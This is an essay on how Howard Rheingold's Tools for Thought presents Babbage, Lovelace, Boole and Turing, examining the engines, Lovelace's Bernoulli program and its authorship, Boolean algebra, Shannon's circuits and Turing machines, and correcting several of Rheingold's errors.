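# Babbage, Lovelace, Boole and Turing in Howard Rheingold's Tools for Thought

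## Rheingold's book and the purpose of its early history

In *Tools for Thought* (1985), the American writer Howard Rheingold tells the history of computers as machines that extend the human mind. The second half of the book covers researchers, still at work when he wrote it, who from the 1950s to the 1970s turned the computer from a calculating machine into something one person could sit at and use. He first goes back to the nineteenth century, and four British figures fill most of the second and third chapters. Charles Babbage (1791–1871) was a mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines but never finished a full-sized one. Ada Lovelace (1815–1852) published notes in 1843 on what the most ambitious of those engines could do and how to program it. George Boole (1815–1864), a largely self-taught mathematician, developed an algebra in which logical statements become equations.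 Alan Turing (1912–1954) described in 1936 an imaginary machine that can imitate any other computing machine, and in 1950 considered whether machines can think.

Rheingold was born in 1947 and, on his website, calls himself a writer, critic and teacher; he has lectured for many years at Stanford and Berkeley. He came to the subject through the engineer Doug Engelbart and Xerox PARC, the photocopier company's research centre in Palo Alto. In a later note on the book, he recalls thinking that the idea of the personal computer came from a few older researchers, whose work was in turn "rooted in older, equally eccentric, equally visionary, work". He thought the journalists then arriving in Silicon Valley had missed this story and were writing instead about teenagers founding companies in garages. He included Babbage in a book about the near future because he believed the personal computer had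 these older roots.

Simon & Schuster published the first edition in 1985, with a subtitle that promised the people and ideas of the next computer revolution. Russ Lockwood (1985), who reviewed it for *Creative Computing*, felt cheated by that promise. He thought the book was well researched but "yet another history of the computer", and graded it D. Others liked it because it was a history. In Edge's *Digerati* (1996), Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, ranks it among the best and earliest histories of applied computer science. The book went out of print, the rights returned to Rheingold, and he put the text online for free. In 2000 MIT Press published a revised edition with follow-up interviews that Rheingold did in 1999 with five of the book's subjects. An announcement that Arun-Kumar Tripathi (2000) forwarded to a scholars' mailing list gives the new subtitle as *The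 History and Future of Mind-Expanding Technology*, which puts the history first.

### The argument of the first chapter

Rheingold writes that around 1955 nearly everyone who designed, programmed or used computers thought of them as devices for mathematical calculation, too costly and delicate for anyone but specialists. In 1950, the people who disagreed could be counted on one hand. They suspected that a computer that responded directly to its user could help that person build and study models, choose between alternatives and look for patterns in large amounts of information. They thought it might even become a medium for communication. Rheingold compares the change he expects to the spread of reading after the invention of movable type, which changed people's lives by giving them access to knowledge.

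Rheingold has a theoretical reason for expecting so much of one device. A computer is a general-purpose machine, and a program is the list of instructions that makes it behave like a particular machine. His third chapter gives the example of a computer that serves as a calculator or a typewriter depending only on its instructions. He explains an algorithm as a step-by-step recipe for performing a calculation. Hardly anyone can add two six-figure numbers in their head, but a ten-year-old with a pencil and the recipe taught at school can do it in under a minute. A program is usually one or more algorithms in a form that a machine can follow. Rheingold reasons that if one machine can follow any such recipe, its usefulness is limited by what people can think of to do with it.

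Rheingold sorts the people in this history into three groups. The "patriarchs" are the early figures whose ideas made computers possible: Babbage, Lovelace, Boole and Turing, then John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon. He once adds "and matriarchs" in brackets to include Lovelace. The "pioneers" are J. C. R. Licklider, Engelbart, Robert Taylor and Alan Kay, who made the computer a personal tool. The "infonauts" are younger people of the 1980s, among them Ted Nelson, who was planning a worldwide electronic library, and Brenda Laurel, who wanted to build simulated worlds for learning and play.

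Rheingold connects the groups with two phrases. He writes of both the patriarchs and the pioneers, "Each of them was trying to create a mental lever." He later says that the pioneers, like their predecessors, wanted "a kind of mental lever" but, unlike most of them, meant it for the whole population. He also describes "a continuous chain of thought", whose links he credits to Greek philosophers, British logicians, Hungarian mathematicians and American inventors.

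Neither phrase is easy to take literally. The chain is something "we can now see", and in the same chapter Rheingold says that almost all of the earliest figures worked in isolation and that many had no idea their thoughts would end up in a machine. In the second chapter he concedes that Babbage's Analytical Engine, the general calculator that Lovelace wrote about, had "remarkably little effect on the later thinkers who created modern computers". That rules out a chain in which each thinker's work led to the next, at least for Babbage. The modern computer does contain ideas that Babbage and Lovelace had, whether or not anyone got those ideas from them. Rheingold has a better case with Boole, because Shannon applied Boole's algebra to switching circuits in the late 1930s.

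The lever is a claim about people's intentions, which is harder to establish. Rheingold says the patriarchs wanted "tools to amplify the power of their own brains", meaning machines to take over the more mechanical parts of thought. Babbage fits this description, but Boole designed no machine, and Rheingold himself remarks that Boole would not have known what to do with a switching circuit. The third chapter offers a way round this by calling an axiomatic system (a set of accepted starting statements, with rules for deriving new ones) "a tool for augmenting human thought". If a method on paper counts as a lever, then Boole was certainly building one, but so were Euclid and the inventor of long division, and the claim no longer distinguishes the computer's ancestors from other mathematicians.

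### Augmentation and artificial intelligence

Augmentation here means using a machine to extend what a human mind can do, while artificial intelligence aims to build a machine that thinks in the person's place. The same equipment may serve for either, so the difference lies in the purpose and in who stays in charge.

Rheingold's model cases are Licklider and Engelbart. In 1957 Licklider, a psychologist at MIT, kept a record of his own working day. Rheingold reports that about 85 per cent of his supposed thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He spent days plotting graphs that took seconds to interpret. As the book presents him, Licklider wanted a mechanical assistant for this clerical work, and also a partnership in which person and computer would think better together than people had ever thought alone. The young founders of artificial intelligence, some of them his acquaintances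 at MIT, were in Rheingold's words "more interested in replacing the scientist than the scientist's file clerk". In its summary, Licklider's 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* has people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines do the work that can be made routine.

Engelbart's aim, according to Rheingold, was to raise humanity's capacity to deal with complicated problems, by giving people computers together with new ways of working suited to them. His example from 1963 was an imaginary writing machine, close to what later users would know as a word processor. It saves typing, but Engelbart thought that the least of it. Somebody who can revise a draft at no cost can bring in new ideas as they come, and may then take on more complex procedures than were worth attempting before, so that a small change at the bottom alters the work at the top. He chose the word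 "augmentation" to separate this from automation, the mere handing over of a task. (The online text of the book has "augmentation" in both places, evidently a slip.)

Rheingold says in his first chapter that, for the immediate future, whether machines can become intelligent matters less than learning to live with "a device that can become whatever we clearly imagine it to be". He still includes artificial intelligence in his account. One of his infonauts, Avron Barr, built expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge, and Rheingold looks forward to computers that are easier to use because their programs are more intelligent.

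The two were never as separate as the contrast with the MIT group suggests. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* is the founding document of augmentation, yet *Licklider 1960* (2023), a set of reading notes on it, points out that Licklider thought the period of amplified human intelligence might be a stage on the way to full automation, though one long enough to be worth planning for. Rheingold has kept to his own ranking of the two. In a message to a mailing list about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, Rheingold (2024) said he preferred to think of them as "a tool for thought that requires knowledgeable use". He doubted that they think or understand, and did not believe they had to in order to be useful. When he posted again that month, under the title *AI for IA* (2024), a reader named Roland Legrand replied that systems able to act on their own initiative make the distinction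 between tool and agent "increasingly problematic".

### Two motives

Near the end of his account of Boole, Rheingold proposes that two kinds of motive drove people towards the computer. Scientists and engineers wanted relief from tedious calculation to free their thoughts for more interesting questions. Mathematicians had a more abstract wish, "to capture the essence of human reason in a set of symbols". Babbage exemplifies the first motive and Boole the second. Babbage used printed tables of logarithms, resented the hours he lost hunting for errors in them, and wanted a machine to do the job properly. Rheingold puts Lovelace between the two men, since she liked the idea of automating laborious sums but was more interested in the principles of instructing a machine.

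Turing is harder to place, and Rheingold classifies him in two ways. At the end of chapter two, he describes Turing as concerned "with the nature of thought and the nature of machines", which puts him beside Boole. In the chapter on Licklider, he lists Turing with Babbage among those who simply needed a tool and got caught up in making it. The tool Turing needed was a definite way to solve mathematical and code-breaking problems.

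The scheme is useful but does not fully serve the book's purpose, because only the first motive is plainly a wish for augmentation. Babbage complained about his tables, and more than a century later Licklider made nearly the same complaint about his graphs. The second motive leads at least as readily to artificial intelligence, since capturing reasoning in symbols brings us closer to a machine that can work the symbols with no reasoner present. Rheingold knows where this led, because in his opening portrait of Turing he credits him with creating the field of artificial intelligence. The history he traces for the mind-amplifying computer is therefore just as much the history of its rival, artificial intelligence, and he does not treat this as a difficulty.

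Rheingold's own account includes causes other than the two motives. Chapter two also covers Herman Hollerith, who built punched-card machines for the United States census of 1890 and was, as Rheingold puts it, neither a mathematician nor a logician but a data processor. He needed to keep track of millions of small facts. The electronic computer came out of war work. ENIAC, the American machine that Rheingold counts as the first of its kind, was built to calculate firing tables for artillery. Rheingold answers that the theory had other, older roots in the search for better systems of symbols. That is fair for Boole and Turing, but the money and the urgency still came from the military.

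### Biography as method, and the sources behind it

Rheingold tells this history through biography, usually covering one or two people per chapter, and he likes eccentric subjects. Babbage feuds with organ-grinders, and Turing cycles in a gas mask and runs with an alarm clock tied to his waist. Their eccentricity is part of the argument, because Rheingold thinks that people at odds with their surroundings were the ones able to see past the accepted use of a machine. It also makes the book pleasant to read. But it is easier to show what somebody was like in a biographical portrait than to explain how an idea worked or whom it reached. In his review of *Tools for Thought* (2021), Jorge Arango warmly praises the book as history, but he came away without a deeper understanding of how computers augment thinking.

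The evidence is also uneven. Rheingold could interview the pioneers, and he quotes Licklider and Engelbart looking back on their careers, but he relied on books for the patriarchs. His notes to chapter two cite B. V. Bowden's collection *Faster than Thought* (1953), Herman Goldstine's history of the computer (1972) and Doris Langley Moore's life of Lovelace (1977). He quotes Babbage's memoir and Lovelace's notes from an anthology that Philip and Emily Morrison edited in 1961. He cites Boole's main book and Turing's two famous papers directly, and for Turing's life he relies on Andrew Hodges's biography, published in 1983, two years before his own book. These were reasonable choices for a popular writer in the early 1980s, especially Hodges's biography, which was thorough.

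Still, Rheingold gets some details wrong. In chapter one he says that von Neumann invented the first electronic digital computer, but in chapter three he correctly names John Mauchly and Presper Eckert as the inventors of ENIAC. He also quotes Licklider as hoping for a partnership that would think "as no human being has ever thought", whereas *Man-Computer Symbiosis* has "no human brain". This misquotation is harmless, but it is a reason to read the older authors in their own publications. A larger limitation concerns Babbage and Lovelace, the two people his story begins with. Rheingold could not use most of the archival work on Babbage's draft programs and Lovelace's mathematical training, because historians did it after 1985.

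## Babbage's engines and Lovelace's notes on programming them

### The Difference Engine

Babbage's first engine was meant to make mathematical tables by repeated addition alone, using a method that also works with pencil and paper. For the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the gaps between them, called first differences, are 3, 5 and 7. The gaps between those, called second differences, are always 2. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next first difference, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25.

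| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| First difference | | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Second difference | | | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The repeated differences of any polynomial (a sum of whole-number powers of a variable, each multiplied by a fixed number) eventually become constant. Those of logarithms and sines do not, but a polynomial can approximate these functions closely over a short interval. The table-maker works through one interval, then starts again with new differences before the error grows too large.

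According to Rojas (2023), in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*, Babbage based the engine on the work of Gaspard de Prony, who had organised table-making in France as a numerical assembly line. Mathematicians chose the polynomials, and workers who needed only basic arithmetic filled in the tables. Such workers were then called "computers". Babbage realised that a column of toothed wheels could hold a number, add another to it and pass the result to the next column. The engine would have let mathematicians do more by taking over the computers' jobs, so whether it counts as augmentation depends on whose work is considered. Rheingold tells the story from the mathematician's point of view, though he also jokes that Babbage's later engine could replace a platoon of "elderly Cornish gentlemen".

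Babbage demonstrated a small working model in 1822 and received government money from 1823, but he never finished the full machine. Rheingold writes that the young Lovelace, on seeing the model, was one of the few to recognise how it differed from earlier calculators. He wrongly describes those calculators as analog devices that measured, unlike Babbage's digital machine, which counted. *Enchantress of Numbers*, an edition of Lovelace's letters, recounts that Blaise Pascal invented an adding machine in 1642 and that Gottfried Leibniz designed one in 1671 that multiplied by repeated addition. Both machines calculated by counting. Rojas remarks that Babbage's wheels stored digits just as traditional mechanical calculators could.

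In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace described more accurately what was new about the Difference Engine. She believed that nobody else had tried to build a machine that worked by successive differences and printed its own results. She also pointed out that it could only add. With seven columns, it performed six additions over and over. It therefore could not have performed the "logical functions" that Rheingold also attributes to it.

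### The Analytical Engine

According to Rojas, the Analytical Engine originated when Babbage, still working on his first machine, saw that he could feed its result column back into the column of the last difference and so compute functions more complex than polynomials. Babbage called this the machine that eats its own tail. He worked on the Analytical Engine, with interruptions, from 1833 until his death. Lovelace insists that the second engine owed nothing to the first, which is hard to reconcile with Rojas's account. She was correcting a common belief that the second engine had grown out of the first as an improved version of it, and may have overstated her case.

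Each column in the Difference Engine both stores a number and adds to it, which makes the columns expensive. Babbage separated the two jobs in the Analytical Engine. The "store" was to hold numbers on columns of wheels, with one wheel for each digit. Lovelace expected at least two hundred columns of thirty or forty wheels each. The "mill" was to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and a printing apparatus was to record the results.

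Babbage first planned to control the mill with pins on rotating barrels, as in a music box, but someone would have had to move the pins for each new function. Around 1836 he switched to punched cards, which the Jacquard loom used to weave patterns. He kept the barrels inside the machine to break each operation into small mechanical movements. Of the three kinds of card, operation cards set the mill to add, multiply and so on, variable cards selected the columns of the store to read from or write to, and number cards supplied constants. Rojas (2024) gives the simplest case in *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine*. To add the numbers in columns 1 and 2 and put the answer in column 3, the engine needs one operation card for addition, and variable cards to send both numbers to the mill and carry the result back.

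The cards make this a different kind of machine because the sequence of steps is no longer part of the mechanism. Babbage designed the Difference Engine to perform six additions and nothing else. On the Analytical Engine, someone who wants another calculation hangs up another string of cards without changing the wheels. Lovelace therefore denied that it shared "common ground with mere 'calculating machines'", and Rheingold is right to quote her. She also saw that the cards could contain wrong instructions even if the mechanism never erred, but she thought this a smaller risk than having people work out starting values by hand, as the Difference Engine required.

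"General" did not yet have the exact meaning Turing gave it in 1936, and nobody could test the claim on a machine. Rheingold says that Babbage's son eventually built a working model, but according to Rojas, Henry Babbage completed a small demonstration model of only part of the mill, in 1910. A project to build a full replica began in 2010 and was still under way in 2023.

### What Lovelace says in the Notes

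Babbage described the engine in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer, published an account of it in French two years later, and Lovelace translated this into English. Babbage recalled asking her why she had not written her own paper, then suggesting that she add notes to Menabrea's. In Rheingold's version, she wrote the notes first and Babbage then urged her to publish them. Her seven notes, A to G, filled 41 pages and the translation 25, according to Rice (2024) in *An Enchantress of Number?*.

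In Note A, Lovelace separates operations from the things they operate on, defining an operation as "any process which alters the mutual relation of two or more things". Ordinary notation blurs the distinction, since the figure 3 may be a quantity or, as an exponent, an instruction to multiply. The engine separates the two physically, with operation cards that specify an operation, such as multiplication, and variable cards that specify which numbers the mill will receive.

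If operations are separate from numbers, they might apply to other things, and Lovelace's example was music. She wrote that if the relations between pitched sounds could be expressed in a form the engine could handle, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". This was a conjecture, since she offered no scheme for turning notes into numbers. Doron Swade, a historian of Babbage's engines, thinks it marks the passage from calculation to computation. In an interview that Fuegi and Francis (2003) quote in *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*, he says that Babbage's engines were "bound by number", whereas Lovelace saw that a number could stand for a letter or a musical note. She wrote that she did not know whether Babbage had ever looked at his engine in this way, so he evidently did not dictate the idea to her, though he may have thought of it himself.

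Elsewhere Lovelace comes close to what Rheingold means by augmentation. She writes in Note A that the engine would let our "actual working powers" keep pace with our theoretical knowledge. In Note F she gives a practical example from astronomy, comparing published calculations of about 295 terms in the moon's motion. Only 101 matched exactly, and in fourteen the astronomers disagreed even about the sign. She thought most such errors arose in the calculation, and that the engine would remove them. The mathematician would still choose the problem and supply the method.

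Several of the Notes deal with repetition. The cards hang in a chain over a prism, which turns to bring each one into action. In Note C, Lovelace explains that the prism can also turn backwards until a group of cards returns to its starting position, then run forwards through the group again. Note E uses the term "cycle" for any set of operations that the engine repeats. Cycles can contain other cycles, an arrangement programmers now call nested loops. Lovelace gives the example of dividing one algebraic series by another. Each term of the answer takes one division, then a multiplication and a subtraction for every term of the divisor. The repeated pairs of multiplication and subtraction form an inner cycle, and the whole procedure, repeated for each further term of the answer, forms an outer one.

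Reusing cards could greatly reduce the number needed. In Note F, Lovelace considers ten equations with ten unknowns and counts 330 steps to eliminate nine of the unknowns. She says three operation cards could do the work of 330. But each step consists of two multiplications and a subtraction, so the three would do the work of 990.

### The Bernoulli program

Note G opens with a warning that the engine cannot originate anything, which Turing took up a century later. It closes with Lovelace's longest example, the calculation of the Bernoulli numbers. These are the coefficients that appear when one writes x/(eˣ − 1) as an infinite series in powers of x. They follow no obvious pattern, but one can calculate each from those before it. Lovelace labels them B₁, B₃, B₅ and so on, where modern books use B₂, B₄, B₆.

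She multiplies the series by (eˣ − 1)/x, also written as a series. The product must equal 1, so the coefficient of every power of x in it must be zero. For the even powers this gives:

0 = −½ × (2n − 1)/(2n + 1) + B₁ × (2n/2) + B₃ × (2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2))/(2 × 3 × 4) + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

Each increase of n by 1 yields one new number. With n = 1, the equation becomes 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ is 1/6. With n = 2, the first term is −½ × 3/5, or −3/10, and B₁ is multiplied by 2. The equation becomes 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃, so B₃ is −1/30.

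Lovelace's printed table lists 25 operations for the case n = 4, but her commentary also covers smaller values. For n = 2, Operations 1 to 6 produce −3/10. Operation 7 subtracts 1 from n and puts the answer, 1, in its own column. Because the answer is not zero, the calculation continues. Operations 8 to 11 multiply B₁ by 2 and add the product to the running total. Operation 12 subtracts another 1 and leaves zero, so the calculation is complete. The last two operations, 24 and 25, move the result to its own column and raise n to 3 for the next round.

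If n had been 1, Operation 7 would have given zero, and the engine would have skipped the middle of the program and stored B₁ at once. Lovelace writes that the engine follows one course or the other "contingently on the one or the other result of Operation 7". This is conditional branching, in which a machine's next step depends on a result it has just computed. For n above 2, Operations 13 to 23 build one more term of the equation and repeat as often as necessary. The same 25 operation cards can therefore be used for every Bernoulli number.

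Hollings, Martin and Rice (2017), in *The Lovelace–De Morgan mathematical correspondence*, describe the table as an execution trace, a record of what each column would hold as the calculation went on. It is not a program in the modern sense; the program itself would have been a stack of punched cards. The University of Oxford's *Ada Lovelace* (2020) reconstructs the procedure in a modern programming language and corrects two mistakes. In Operation 4 the division is upside down. Operation 24 transfers the total without reversing its sign, so B₃ would come out as +1/30, although Lovelace had said that her table left signs aside. The same page also criticises the lack of a condition for repeating Operations 13 to 23. The table has none, but in her commentary Lovelace gives Operation 23 the same job as Operation 7.

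### Loops, jumps and the subroutine library

Rheingold credits Lovelace with three techniques that programmers still use. He says she created the loop by inventing an instruction to back up the card reader, came up with the conditional jump, and noted the value of keeping a library of often-used procedures, or subroutines, that a program could call.

By her own account, Lovelace did not invent the loop. In Note C she reports that a method of "backing" the cards "was devised", names no inventor, and refers the reader to page 16 of Menabrea's paper, which he had based on Babbage's talks. Rojas also finds that Babbage's design provided for repeating an operation a fixed number of times. Lovelace's achievement, a respectable one, was the analysis of repetition in Note E, which included a definition, a notation, and a way of ranking cycles by how deeply they nest.

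Rheingold has more evidence for the conditional jump, since Operation 7 depends on one. Yet Lovelace describes what the engine would do, never the instruction that would make it do so. She treats the ability to change course as an existing feature of the machine and again cites Menabrea, who had discussed how it would cope with values passing through zero and infinity. The evidence for the mechanism is in Babbage's papers. Rojas, following the historian Allan Bromley, describes a test of whether a column holds zero. If it does, the engine reads two numbers, using one to wind back the operation cards and the other to wind back the variable cards. Bromley worked this out from plans that Babbage completed by 1846, so the details may be later than the Notes. He found no explicit provision for jumping forwards, though nothing ruled it out. Rheingold's jump to "any part of the sequence" therefore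 goes beyond the evidence for either Lovelace or Babbage.

Lovelace's Notes do not describe a library of subroutines. The nearest thing is a remark in Note A that the cards for a formula, once made, will work for any numbers. Lovelace is describing the reuse of a whole program there, not one program calling another. When Rojas wanted a subroutine for the Analytical Engine, he had to devise it himself, using a number kept in a spare column to show where the cards should resume afterwards.

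### Who wrote the first program?

According to Rojas, Babbage drafted 26 programs for the engine between 1836 and 1840, and they survive among his papers in London. The earliest dated one, from August 1837, solves a pair of simultaneous equations. Babbage was the first programmer if the term means the first person to write out steps for such a machine. Lovelace was not quite the first in print either, because Menabrea's 1842 paper already had tables of operations for the engine, though her work was much more elaborate.

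Some historians have gone further and denied that she could have written it. Bromley concluded in 1990 that there was no evidence she had ever prepared a program and that her letters to Babbage showed she "did not have the knowledge to do so". More recently, the writer Herbert Bruderer has cited Bromley and Swade to support his view that she does not deserve her fame as the first programmer. Much of the case against her mathematics goes back to Dorothy Stein's 1985 biography. The most damaging evidence is a group of letters to her tutor, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, in which Lovelace struggles with an elementary exercise on functions. Stein dated them to November 1842, just before work on the Notes began.

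Hollings and colleagues re-examined the correspondence, of which 63 letters survive. De Morgan taught Lovelace largely by post for about eighteen months from the summer of 1840. He had her fill gaps in algebra and trigonometry, then took her through differential and integral calculus. His encyclopaedia articles led her to the Bernoulli numbers in the autumn of 1841. Rheingold links the conditional jump to her "gifts as a logician" and calls De Morgan the foremost logician of his time, but the course was in calculus. Lovelace did not write the year on her letters about the exercise. Somebody later pencilled "1842" on one of them, but De Morgan's reply in the same exchange is dated 14 November 1840. So she was a beginner when she got stuck, and by late 1841 she was studying second-order differential equations.

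Rice also answers two lesser criticisms of Lovelace. In 1835 she could not derive a trigonometric identity by substitution, but her textbook taught the subject through geometry and never mentioned negative angles. She also translated a misprint in Menabrea's paper without noticing that it made nonsense of a sentence, but apparently nobody else noticed for 110 years, including Babbage and Turing. These replies refute the argument that she lacked the necessary mathematics, but they do not show that she was the sole author of the Notes, as Rice himself says, much less that she was a genius.

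Lovelace's letters to Babbage from the summer of 1843 are more direct evidence of who did what. In one she proposes using the Bernoulli numbers as the demonstration, an idea Freiberger (2015) credits to her in *Analysing Ada, continued*, but she ends the letter "Give me the necessary data and formulae." Babbage later recalled that he wrote out the algebra to save her trouble and that she sent it back after finding a "grave mistake" in it. He had also discussed Bernoulli numbers and the engine in a letter of about January 1841. In other letters that Fuegi and Francis print, Lovelace reports drawing up the table and diagram with extreme care, and corrects a passage on how the variable cards would repeat. Fuegi and Francis date that correction to 4 July and her request for the formulae to 10 July. She is unlikely to have corrected the program before asking for the algebra, so at least one of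 the dates is probably wrong.

These letters contradict Bromley's statement that there was no evidence of Lovelace preparing a program. The historian Thomas Misa (2022), in *Comment on: "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?"*, agrees with Bruderer that the title "first programmer" is an anachronism, but holds that the archives support her authorship of the step-by-step procedure. Misa (2023), in *Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace, and the Bernoulli Numbers*, adds that giving Lovelace credit does not take it away from Babbage. The letters support his account of the collaboration, with much of the algebra coming from Babbage and the table from Lovelace. They do not show how much of the plan behind the table the two had already settled in conversation.

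## Boole's algebra of logic and Turing's universal machine

Rheingold thinks Boole, who never designed a machine, mattered more to the modern computer than Babbage did, and doubts that computers would have reached electronic speeds without Boole's algebra. Rheingold says the idea came to Boole at seventeen as he walked across a meadow, and that Boole worked it out on paper two decades later.

### Logic as algebra

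A letter in Boole's algebra selects a class of things. If x selects men and y selects mortal beings, then xy selects whatever is both. The number 1 stands for everything under discussion and 0 for nothing, so 1 − x is everything except men. Most of the rules come from school algebra. For example, xy equals yx, because the order of selection makes no difference. The exception is x² = x, because selecting men twice gives the same class as selecting them once.

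A syllogism then becomes a short calculation. "All men are mortal" is x = xy, because picking out the mortals among men leaves all the men. If s selects Socrates, "Socrates is a man" is s = sx. Putting xy in place of x gives s = sxy. Since sx equals s, this simplifies to s = sy, which means that Socrates is mortal. Anyone who knew the rules could do this without knowing what the letters stood for.

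Boole's system includes classes such as the class of men, so Rheingold is not quite right to describe it as having "only two quantities", the Universe and Nothing. But Boole's laws also hold for an algebra in which every letter equals either 0 or 1, and this version suits anything with two states, such as a statement that is true or false.

Modern Boolean algebra differs from Boole's own. He wrote x + y only for classes with no members in common, and gave x + x no meaning as a class. Today x + y covers everything in either class or both, so x + x = x, a rule the logician William Stanley Jevons proposed in 1864. Boole also used division. If x is men and y is mortal beings, x = xy means that all men are mortal. From this he would get y = x/x and expand it into x + (0/0)(1 − x). He read 0/0 as an unknown share, so the equation means that mortal beings consist of all men plus some, all or none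 of everything else. This conclusion is correct, but it has to be derived differently in modern Boolean algebra, which has no division.

Rheingold also gets the date of Boole's work wrong. He says it appeared only after Lovelace died, in 1852, and that it would have helped her greatly had she lived a few years longer. But Boole published *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic* in 1847, and it already contains the equation for "all men are mortal". Rheingold probably made this mistake because the only work by Boole he cites is the longer *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*, from 1854. Lovelace could have read the 1847 book, though it came too late for her Notes of 1843.

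Boole believed that his algebra described how the mind works. Rheingold disagrees, saying that human reason has proved "far more complicated, ambiguous, unpredictable" than formal logic. This fits Rheingold's case for augmentation, since a machine that handles logic takes over only one part of thinking. But the contrast makes Boole seem more naive than he was. Towards the end of his 1854 book, he describes his laws as those of correct reasoning, which people constantly break.

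### Shannon's switches

In 1937 Claude Shannon, then a graduate student at MIT, applied this algebra to electrical relays, switches that open and close under the control of a current. Let x equal 1 when switch x is closed and 0 when it is open. Two switches in a row pass current only if both are closed, which is xy. Two switches on parallel wires pass current if either is closed, which is x + y in the modern sense. (Shannon himself used 0 for closed and 1 for open, which gives a mirror image of the same algebra.)

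Suppose an engineer connects a lamp by two parallel paths. One passes through switch x alone. The other passes through a second contact, which opens and closes together with x, and then through switch y. The lamp lights when x + xy equals 1. If x is 0, both terms are 0 and the lamp stays dark. If x is 1, the first path is complete and the position of y makes no difference. So x + xy = x, and the engineer can remove the second path, including switch y. The calculation depends on the modern meaning of the plus sign, because Boole's own addition would not have allowed overlapping terms such as x and xy.

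Shannon's thesis also covered the reverse process, designing a circuit from a logical rule. According to *The universe as quantum computer* (2013), he showed how to build any Boolean function from switches, including the functions needed for general digital computation, and this profoundly influenced how computers were built in America and Britain. This is good evidence for ranking Boole above Babbage in influence. It does not support Rheingold's stronger suggestion that electronic speed depended on Boole, because engineers wired relays by trial and error before Shannon, and the speed came from replacing relays with vacuum tubes.

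### The doubling machine

Rheingold describes a formal system as a kind of game, defined by its tokens, starting position and legal moves. Chess is a formal system, and so is the calculation about Socrates, where the tokens are letters and signs, the premises are the starting position, and the moves replace one expression with an equal one. Rheingold credits Turing with showing that a very simple machine could make such moves by itself.

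Turing was trying to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert, which asks whether there is a definite method for deciding if any given mathematical statement is provable. Showing that no such method exists requires an exact definition of a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that Turing began with a person calculating in a child's squared exercise book and reduced the work to the simplest possible actions. The result was an imaginary machine that could read and write on a paper tape divided into squares, one square at a time.

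Rheingold's example machine doubles a row of Xs. The rest of the squares on the tape hold Os, and the tape can always be made longer. The machine either changes the symbol in front of it or moves one square left or right, then goes to the next instruction.

| Instruction | If the square holds X | If the square holds O |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write O, go to 2 | stop |
| 2 | stop | move right, go to 3 |
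| 3 | move right, repeat 3 | move right, go to 4 |
| 4 | move right, repeat 4 | write X, go to 5 |
| 5 | move right, repeat 5 | write X, go to 6 |
| 6 | move left, repeat 6 | move left, go to 7 |
| 7 | move left, go to 8 | stop |
| 8 | move left, repeat 8 | move right, go to 1 |

The machine starts on the left-hand X of a pair. Instruction 1 erases that X by writing an O, and Instruction 2 moves the machine right. Instruction 3 moves it past the other original X and then past an O, which remains as a gap between the old Xs and the new ones. Instruction 4 writes a new X, and Instruction 5 moves the machine past it and writes another.

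Instruction 6 brings the machine back across the new Xs and the gap. At Instruction 7 the machine finds that an original X is left, so Instruction 8 returns it to the start of the remaining originals and the process begins again. In the second round the machine erases the last original and adds two more Xs at the right. This time it finds an O at Instruction 7 and stops with four Xs on the tape.

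The whole run takes 25 instructions. Rheingold says 26 steps, apparently because he counts his 26 pictures of the tape, one of which shows the starting position. Instruction 7 is a conditional branch that checks whether there is more to do, much like Operation 7 in Lovelace's Bernoulli program. The table doesn't specify the number of Xs, so the same instructions can turn five Xs into ten.

Turing claimed that such machines could carry out any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent definition of calculability slightly earlier, using a different approach. Nobody can strictly prove the claim, now called the Church–Turing thesis, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. Church thought Turing's version made the thesis more convincing because it starts from what a person does when calculating.

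### One machine for every table

The doubling machine can only double. Tripling requires a different table, which would seem to require a different machine. Turing avoided the need for a separate machine by writing the table itself on the tape.

Any consistent code will do. For example, 1 could stand for X, 2 for O, 3 for a move left and 4 for a move right, with each number written as a row of that many Xs. Under the first entry in the doubling table, a machine at Instruction 1 that reads X writes O and goes to Instruction 2. This entry is 1, 1, 2, 2 in numbers and XOXOXXOXX on the tape, where single Os separate the numbers. Longer runs of Os can separate one entry from the next, and the whole table from the row of Xs to be doubled.

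A universal machine follows its own fixed table to carry out the coded table of another machine. It records on the tape which instruction the imitated machine has reached and which square that machine is on. It searches the coded table for the entry that matches the current instruction and symbol, changes the symbol or the position as the entry specifies, updates the record and searches again. If it finds no matching entry, it stops, as the imitated machine would have. The process is slow, but switching from doubling to tripling only requires changing what is on the tape.

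Babbage's cards also let one machine do many jobs, but they kept the instructions apart from the numbers in the store. The universal machine's tape holds both in the same form, so one program can take another as its data. Rheingold uses this idea to explain programming languages. An assembler is a program that translates short words into the machine's numerical code, and other programs translate languages such as BASIC, in which a person can type "PRINT 2 + 3". Each layer lets people describe what they want in terms closer to their own.

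Rheingold's claim that digital computers are universal Turing machines is slightly too strong, because a real computer has limited memory and Turing's tape is endless. The difference does not matter for any calculation that fits in the computer's memory.

### What no program can decide

Programs that examine other programs also have a limit. Suppose a program H can take any program and any input and always report correctly whether the program will eventually stop. A programmer could then use H to build another program, Q. Given the text of a program P, Q runs H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If P would stop, Q loops forever; otherwise, Q stops.

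When Q is given its own text, it loops for ever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

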